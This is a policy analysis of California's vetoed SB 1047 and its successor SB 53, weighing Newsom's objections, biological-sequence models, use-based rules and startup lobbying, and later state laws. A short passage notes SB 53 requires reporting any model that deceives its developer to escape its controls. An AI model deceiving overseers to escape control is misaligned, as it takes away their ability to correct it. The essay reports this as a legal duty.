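SB 1047 could not have kept up with the technology, because the state agency could not have lowered the $100 million floor. The bill also told the agency to consider how much computing was used to train covered models that seemed likely to cause critical harm, but it did not tell the agency to look at dangerous models the bill didn't cover, where Newsom expected the trouble.

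But general abilities tend to appear first in expensive models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in computing used to train frontier language models at about fivefold a year, so the leaders keep moving ahead while others catch up. If a chatbot became able to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the first to do so would probably have been a covered model. Its developer would have had to test for that ability and send the Attorney General its assessment, so the state would have known what cheaper models might do later. The computing needed for the same ability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or in about seven months if it improved sixtyfold a year, and even seven months' warning would be better than none.

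### Models built for biology

Newsom's point is stronger for models that are cheap from the start. Some models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of text and can propose new sequences. EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, used about 10^24 FLOP to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, used about twice as much for Evo 2, a DNA model it released in 2025. At the 2024 price of computing, those runs would have cost roughly $1.4 million and $2.8 million.

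These models can do things that matter for safety. In 2025, researchers used Arc's Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data as a precaution. SB 1047 would not have required this, because both models were far below its thresholds.

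The federal government had already addressed this problem with two thresholds. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in SB 1047. The order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A run of that size would have cost about $140,000 at 2024 prices. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and its duties were much lighter than SB 1047's, but it shows that lawmakers can combine a high threshold for general models with a low one for a specialised kind that worries them. Newsom could have signed SB 1047 and asked the legislature for a short bill on biological models the following year.

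That second bill would have regulated a startup and a nonprofit institute, the kind of developers that SB 1047's opponents said they were protecting.

The two kinds of model may also not be equally dangerous. A sequence model can propose a protein or a genome, but someone still needs the skill to make it and test whether it works. A powerful chatbot might help an amateur with those steps. The risks probably add to each other, which is a reason to regulate both kinds of model.

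### Missing some dangers and doing no good

Newsom gave no evidence that the public would have mistaken SB 1047 for complete protection. Wiener had said publicly and repeatedly that it covered only the largest models. People could also have seen roughly what it covered from the protocols and audit reports that developers would have published.

The argument would also count against the 17 AI bills Newsom had signed in the previous month, since each dealt with only a few particular problems. He did not worry, for example, that a law against election deepfakes would make Californians complacent about biological attacks, which it does nothing to stop.

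The false confidence would have to be large to justify a veto. Suppose covered models account for 40% of the risk of an AI catastrophe and SB 1047 would have cut that part by a quarter, reducing total risk by 10%. The bill would do more harm than good only if false confidence raised the risk from all other models, which make up the other 60%, by more than a sixth. These numbers are invented, and the threshold would be much lower if the bill would have achieved almost nothing. But a law can be worth having even if it leaves most of a risk unaddressed.

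A more serious objection would have been that legislators rarely return to a subject, so a narrow law might use up the chance to pass a broader one. But that argument would have fit poorly with Newsom's promise to work on the issue again in the next session.

### "Even the most basic functions"

The bill's enrolled text based its duties on the model and did not mention functions. A developer had to test a covered model before using or releasing it, but a clinic that then used the model to schedule appointments would have had no duties to the state.

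Newsom's sentence accurately describes one situation. If a company spent $150 million training a model and used it only to answer customers' questions about parcels, it would still have needed a protocol, a shutdown capability and a yearly audit. Because the risk was low, reasonable care would have required fewer safeguards, but those three duties would have been the same. The limited duty exemption might have helped such a company, but the Assembly committee had removed it in June after industry attacked it.

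Few companies would spend $150 million on a model that could do only one narrow task. General models are expensive because they can do many things, and a customer who can ask one about a parcel can also ask it about nerve agents. The bill therefore focused on a model's capabilities rather than its intended use.

Mowshowitz went too far when he replied that a developer was "in the clear" once it had established that its model was safe to release, because the audits, annual statements and incident reports continued for as long as the model stayed in use. He was right that none of these requirements depended on the task the model was used for.

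Newsom's demand for evidence was fair in one respect. SB 1047 set its threshold above every model that then existed, so nobody had measured how dangerous a model of that size would be. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", pointing to the eminent researchers who had helped write it. Their involvement was a reason to take the bill seriously, but expert judgement about future models is not a measurement. However, the tests and audits the bill required would have produced measurements, and Newsom had few better ways to get the empirical analysis he wanted of the most capable models.

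### Regulating uses instead of models

Someone could agree with both the startups and Newsom by arguing that the state should regulate how people use AI but not how they build models. A small model that helped run a power station would then face strict rules, a huge model that wrote birthday cards would not, and no developer would have to give the state a safety protocol for training. Andrew Ng held roughly this view, and it is the most natural reading of Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored where a system was used.

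Rules about how AI models are used are a problem for startups because they fall on the companies that use models, as most startups do. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an imaginary firm, LegalCo, that fine-tunes OpenAI's latest model to do paralegal work. Under such rules, LegalCo would have most of the responsibility for safety, rather than OpenAI. That may well be sensible, since LegalCo knows what its clients need, but it would give a small company the duties that SB 1047 gave to a large one.

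Businesses have opposed California's attempts at such rules. According to KQED, nearly 100 companies, including Pfizer, Blue Shield of California and the dating app Bumble, opposed a 2024 bill on discrimination by AI systems, which failed. Its successor, AB 1018, would have required developers to check for bias in tools used for hiring, lending and housing. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the bill's author held it back in September 2025, partly because the industry objected.

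In 2024 Newsom signed another AI bill, AB 2013, that made far fewer allowances for small developers than SB 1047 did. It requires anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians to publish a description of its training data, including who owned the data and whether it contained personal information. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but not small companies or open models. It also applies to people who substantially modify an existing system, which Mowshowitz assumed would usually include fine-tuning. If so, the X-ray company could have to publish this description, though SB 1047 would have required no paperwork from it.

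Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, warned after the veto that rules on how AI is used could become far more burdensome. He pointed out that companies seeking contracts with California already had to document all their uses of generative AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a technology think tank, predicted that opponents would regret turning down a bill that covered only frontier models.

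Rules about how AI is used are also poorly suited to the catastrophes SB 1047 targeted. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent at home, the chatbot is not in a high-risk environment, making a critical decision or using sensitive data, so it would meet none of Newsom's three tests. Astral Codex Ten points out that a terrorist group such as al-Qaeda would also be unlikely to obey Californian rules on how it used a model. The tests work much better for other harms, such as a badly designed system cutting off a city's electricity.

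Newsom also hints in his message at another way to reconcile the two views, by judging each system on its "actual risks" regardless of what it cost to build. A perfectly informed regulator would do that, but a real one would have to test every model, including the cheap ones, to learn which were dangerous. Small developers would have to pay for the tests or at least cooperate with them. SB 1047 used a crude threshold to spare them that burden.

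### Who believed the explanation?

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener wrote that the veto message faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". This criticism is slightly unfair, since a law can miss dangerous small models and also put needless duties on harmless uses of large ones. He also complained that Newsom's office had raised none of these objections while there was still time to change the bill. KQED's *California Blinks* reports him saying that Newsom's office had not engaged with his at all as the bill went through the legislature.

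Other supporters did not believe Newsom's stated reason. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill with a lower threshold. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether anyone in California thought this was the real reason. Astral Codex Ten claimed that nobody opposed SB 1047 because it spared small models, which is nearly right. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had argued in the spring that small malicious models could be worse than large responsible ones, and the researcher Ashwinee Panda thought Newsom "remarkably prescient" because distillation would spread dangerous abilities to smaller models. But the Chamber was arguing against the bill and never asked legislators to extend it to small models.

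Supporters of the veto mostly praised it for reasons other than its main argument. Jim Wunderman, head of the Bay Area Council, a business group, thought the bill would have "put the brakes on" AI in California. *A victory for innovation and open source*, a letter on Andrew Ng's DeepLearning.AI site, quoted Newsom's remarks about evidence with approval and thanked Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yann LeCun for helping to defeat the bill. The letter's title calls the veto a victory for open source, which Newsom had not mentioned.

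Anthropic's Jack Clark called the final bill imperfect but promising and welcomed Newsom's agreement that the industry needed rules.

### What else may have moved the governor

Newsom had given a different reason 12 days earlier. At a conference in San Francisco on 17 September, he said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development and about the state losing its dominance in the field, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). These concerns were much closer to what investors and founders had been telling him. He also spoke of weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, which anticipated his demand for evidence in the veto message.

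Newsom seems to have been undecided that month. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) describes him listening backstage while two experts argued over the bill, and wavering himself. He told the newspaper that with a bill like this, the outcome depended on how persuasive the last caller had been.

The rest is reporting and inference. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year. It listed several pressures on him:

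- Ron Conway, an investor who had long supported Newsom, and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, opposed the bill.
- California's budget depends heavily on income tax from wealthy technology workers and investors.
- Bay Area Democrats in Congress, including Pelosi and Lofgren, campaigned against the bill.
- A run for president would be harder without the industry's donors.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Conway was also among the technology investors and executives who each gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a hostile commentary, adds that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist.

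None of this proves that donors or ambition led Newsom to veto the bill. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, told Politico that the governor rejected the idea that one had to be the industry's friend or its enemy. Newsom had also signed a law that year restricting addictive social media feeds for children, over the opposition of the Chamber of Progress. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED a more mundane explanation. He said few people in Sacramento could predict how SB 1047 would affect the industry, and with so many companies calling it dangerous, a veto may have looked safer.

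If that is what happened, the startups' warnings swayed Newsom even though he left them out of his message. Mowshowitz tried to test the warnings against the stock market. On the day of Newsom's "chilling effect" remarks, the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%, but the share prices of the big AI companies barely moved, either that day or on the first trading day after the veto. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect SB 1047 to cripple the industry, though smaller harms would not have shown up in share prices. A $50 million cost to Google, which was worth about $2 trillion, would have been 0.0025% of its value, and the startups at the centre of the argument had no public share price.

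## What happened to the predictions once California passed a narrower law?

Newsom signed Wiener's next AI bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law, called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It kept SB 1047's computing threshold but left out most of the duties that startups and open-source developers had objected to. Its first year therefore offers some evidence about whether regulating large models drives away small companies, but almost none about the effects of SB 1047's shutdown, audit and release rules.

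### The expert group's report

After the veto, Newsom asked three people to advise the state on AI: Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047's kill-switch requirement in Fortune; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished the report in June. Two of the outside experts who reviewed the draft, Yoshua Bengio and Ion Stoica, had taken opposite sides on the bill.

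Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which AI companies publish more about how they manage risks, outside researchers can test the models, employees can safely raise concerns, and the government collects reports of serious incidents. They expected disclosure to cost companies little, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

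The group also compared four ways of deciding which developers a law should cover.

| Basis for a threshold | Example | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's size | Employees or revenue | Misses small companies with powerful models; may catch big companies that are only trying out AI |
| Cost of development | FLOP used in training | Goes out of date quickly; predicts risk poorly |
| The model's abilities | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Unknown until the model exists; experts disagree about which tests to trust |
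| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Unknown until release; developers of open models may never find out |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised against using ordinary measures of company size to decide which developers a rule should cover. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look small by number of employees. The report also advised against using computing power alone, which it thought worked best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserved closer attention. But it added that a threshold should match the purpose of the rule, and that an exemption based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate if lawmakers want to encourage young companies.

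The group's findings gave both sides of the 2024 argument some support. Opponents had called SB 1047's thresholds arbitrary, and the group agreed that computing is a weak proxy for danger. Supporters could point out that the group still found computing the most attractive measure of cost, since a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders can sometimes check it. The group was less keen on measuring cost in dollars, which it thought was hard to compare between developers. It also described SB 1047 as relying on a $100 million training cost and left out the bill's 10^26 FLOP threshold.

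### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

The final wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in a database of AI legislation. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

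| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same |
| Money test | Over $100 million of computing, for all developers' duties | Over $500 million of yearly revenue, for the heavier duties only |
| Fine-tuning another company's model | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | Apparently over 10^26 FLOP of the company's own computing |
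| Safety plan | Developer had to take reasonable care | Large developers publish a plan and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
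| Who can change the thresholds | State agency (FLOP only) | Legislature |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Required | Not required |

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk and how it protects the model's weights. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The developer, not the state, decides what the framework promises, but the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

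Smaller frontier developers have much lighter duties. When they release a model, they must publish their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A company could write this in an afternoon and include it in the model's ordinary documentation. These developers must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and tell the employees who handle such risks about their whistleblower rights. The law's penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

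Whistleblower lawsuits are the main legal risk for the smaller group. An employee who shows that raising a concern contributed to their dismissal can win unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

SB 53 does not make developers liable for catastrophes in the way SB 1047 would have. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Wiener's office, states that the bill creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, contrasts this with SB 1047's duty to prevent misuse by other people. Existing negligence law still applies.

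### Which changes answered the startups?

Several of the changes came late. The July 2025 version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved would have required yearly audits from 2030, set the revenue test at $100 million and let the Attorney General redefine which developers the bill covered. By September, Wiener had removed the audits, raised the revenue test to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee described these changes as responses to opponents' concerns.

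The revenue test addressed the startups' strongest complaint about direct harm, because a young company just above the computing threshold now has only the lighter duties. Even Reflection, whose chip contract comes to $1.8 billion a year, could train a model well above the threshold and avoid the heavier duties if its revenue stays below $500 million.

The revenue threshold is generous to startups, but it also shows why the expert group distrusted measures of company size. A company with $1.8 billion a year to spend on chips can afford a safety framework, but its revenue may still be low, because investors can fund a frontier developer for years before it has many customers.

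Other changes dealt with narrower fears:

- The power to change the thresholds went back to the legislature. Engine had worried in 2024 that a regulator might gradually extend SB 1047 to smaller companies. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes.
- Contractors lost their place in the whistleblower rules. This removed the one duty that SB 1047 would have put on some small companies that had never trained a model, though it also left outside safety testers without the law's protection.
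- The July bill would have made large developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. The final law doesn't mention shutdown at all.
- Statements that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds don't count as misleading, and the penalty for misleading ones is civil. A founder has no perjury certificate to sign.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few places. It sets no minimum training cost, so cheaper computing will bring more companies into its lighter tier. This revives Andreessen Horowitz's worry that ordinary companies would eventually cross the threshold, although the duties are now trivial for a company with little revenue.

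Large developers also have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. All frontier developers have to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047 had neither rule in this form.

### Newsom's objection to model size

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models, then signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold. A cheap biological model that SB 1047 would have missed is also outside SB 53. The legislature admitted this gap in the law's text, writing that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that California may then need more legislation.

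Governor Newsom's office (2025), in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, presented the law as both boosting innovation and protecting the public. Newsom could fairly say SB 53 met some of his other objections. It followed the recommendations of experts he had chosen, its disclosures should produce evidence, and it imposes no strict standards on harmless uses of a large model. But if SB 1047 would have given the public a false sense of security, a weaker law covering the same models should too.

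In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet told legislators that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". In their letter, which the committee reprinted, they quoted the expert group's warning about company size and complained that the bill failed to deal with "small but malicious models". A year earlier, CCIA had published a letter warning that SB 1047 would hurt companies far smaller than Big Tech, but it was now objecting to a provision that protected those companies. The associations may sincerely think that a law should follow risk regardless of a developer's size, but their largest members would also benefit if smaller competitors had the same duties.

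### Did the startups' objections change?

By then, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had helped the AI companies Anyscale and Sourcegraph and the energy company Exowatt to launch the American Innovators Network in April 2025. The network lobbies for what it calls "Little Tech". Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) reports that a former adviser to Paul Ryan, the former Republican Speaker of the House, would run it.

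The group's main target that summer was the RAISE Act, New York's bill on frontier models. City & State New York's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) quotes a memo in which the group supported regulation of "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but argued that the New York bills went much too far. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) described the two investment firms as backing a "lobbying blitz" for a veto. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the group also asked the US Senate to support a pause on state AI regulation, which would presumably have stopped laws like SB 53.

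The response to SB 53 itself was milder. The Assembly committee's September 2025 list of opponents does not include either investment firm, Engine, Mozilla, EleutherAI or Hugging Face, and none of them is listed as a supporter. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, so the lists are weak evidence of what each group thought.

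In *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), the network said it shared the law's aim of making AI more transparent. It did not mention prison, kill switches or a ban on open source. Its remaining objection was that regulating models state by state would create "a patchwork of 50-state compliance regimes" that would hurt small companies.

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said SB 53 had "thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). But he repeated part of the firm's old argument, warning that regulating how companies develop AI "risks squeezing out startups" and entrenching the biggest companies.

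SB 53 seems unlikely to squeeze out startups directly, because its expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Its fixed costs fall on large companies and spare their smaller rivals, the reverse of the "regressive tax" that the firm's partner Anjney Midha described in 2024. McCune's warning makes more sense as a fear that later laws might keep the approach and drop the exemptions.

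The patchwork argument is better, but it does not fit frontier-model laws very well. A startup that trains models with far less than 10^26 FLOP has no duties under SB 53, and would still have none if other states copied the law. Laws on how people use AI are more likely to create a burdensome patchwork for small companies. Colorado, for example, has passed a law that puts a duty of care on developers and users of certain systems that make decisions about people. Yet the network said it could support rules about high-risk applications.

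SB 53 also slightly reduces overlap with local and federal rules. It overrides new city and county rules about catastrophic risks from frontier models and lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Lima-Strong reports that OpenAI welcomed the law as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government".

Other critics hardly adjusted their arguments. In a July 2025 letter, the Chamber of Progress wrote that SB 53 would create "a heavy administrative burden" for startups and could push AI development out of the state or abroad. It also criticized the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the bill's only compute threshold at the time was 10^26 FLOP. The committee was about to add a $100 million revenue test to protect small companies. Like several complaints about SB 1047, the letter seems to have been written about a different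 version of the bill.

Some large companies changed their positions. Meta had opposed SB 1047, but KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a spokesperson who called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 and praised its exemptions for smaller companies. A few startups also supported SB 53, including Elicit, which makes AI research tools, and Scorecard, which runs a platform for building AI agents.

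Most of the 2024 objections to particular duties disappeared once those duties were dropped, which suggests that many opponents were sincere. People who opposed regulating models at all kept objecting after every concession, and no amendment to SB 1047 would have satisfied them.

### The law's first eleven months

There is still little evidence about SB 53's effects. Large developers publish their frameworks on their own websites, and the law sets up no public register of them. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first summary of safety incidents, and the Attorney General must produce the first summary of whistleblower reports. National Law Review lists the same month as the deadline for the design of CalCompute, so the public computing cluster is still being planned.

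Those reports will cover incidents and whistleblowers, but they will not settle the argument about startups, because SB 53 does not require anyone to record what compliance cost, which models companies held back or which companies left the state.

The frameworks would be weak evidence in any case, because the main companies had them before the law required them. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and others, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. Meta had published its framework in early 2025. The added cost for these companies was probably small, but we can't infer from that what a newcomer would spend to write and follow its first framework.

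Few, if any, ordinary startups could have had duties under SB 53 in 2026, because their training runs were still far below the computing threshold set in the law. This is true regardless of how California enforces it.

Investment in new frontier developers continued after SB 53 took effect. Months later, Reflection's chip contract began in July 2026, and Jeff Dean and his colleagues launched Discovery Loop in August. These examples are evidence against the claim that any state law on large models would drive investors away. They don't show that the law had no effect, since some smaller deals might have been larger without it.

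Total funding would be a poor measure of the law's effect, because it also reflects chip prices, interest rates and how much money investors expect AI to make. Comparing California with other states would remove some of these influences but still miss much of the effect, because SB 53, like SB 1047, does not limit its definition of a developer to companies in California. If the law applies to a company in Texas that sells to Californians, it may discourage investment in both states.

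The predictions about open models are the least tested. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark after SB 53 took effect, but the law does not forbid publishing weights, and Meta had signalled the change earlier. SB 53 also puts no general duty on developers to guard against misuse of modified copies. The California Chamber's coalition asked legislators to state that a developer's obligations end once an unrelated company has substantially modified its model, but they did not add this. The remaining risk for open developers is mostly about reporting. A developer that learns someone has misused a modified copy may have to decide whether the incident involved "its" model.

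Opponents have moved much of their effort to Washington. The American Innovators Network (2026) announced in April that it had more than doubled in size in its first year, and pointed to the federal AI legislation that Congress was debating. If Congress overrides state laws on frontier models, SB 53 may not be in force long enough for its effects to become clear.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and brings back SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final law allows up to $1 million and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York has also opened a register of large developers, which California lacks.

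Illinois's SB 315 comes closer to SB 1047. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, two years later than SB 1047's would have. They will show whether enough competent auditors exist and what they charge, but not whether a young company could have afforded an audit, because the requirement applies only to large developers.
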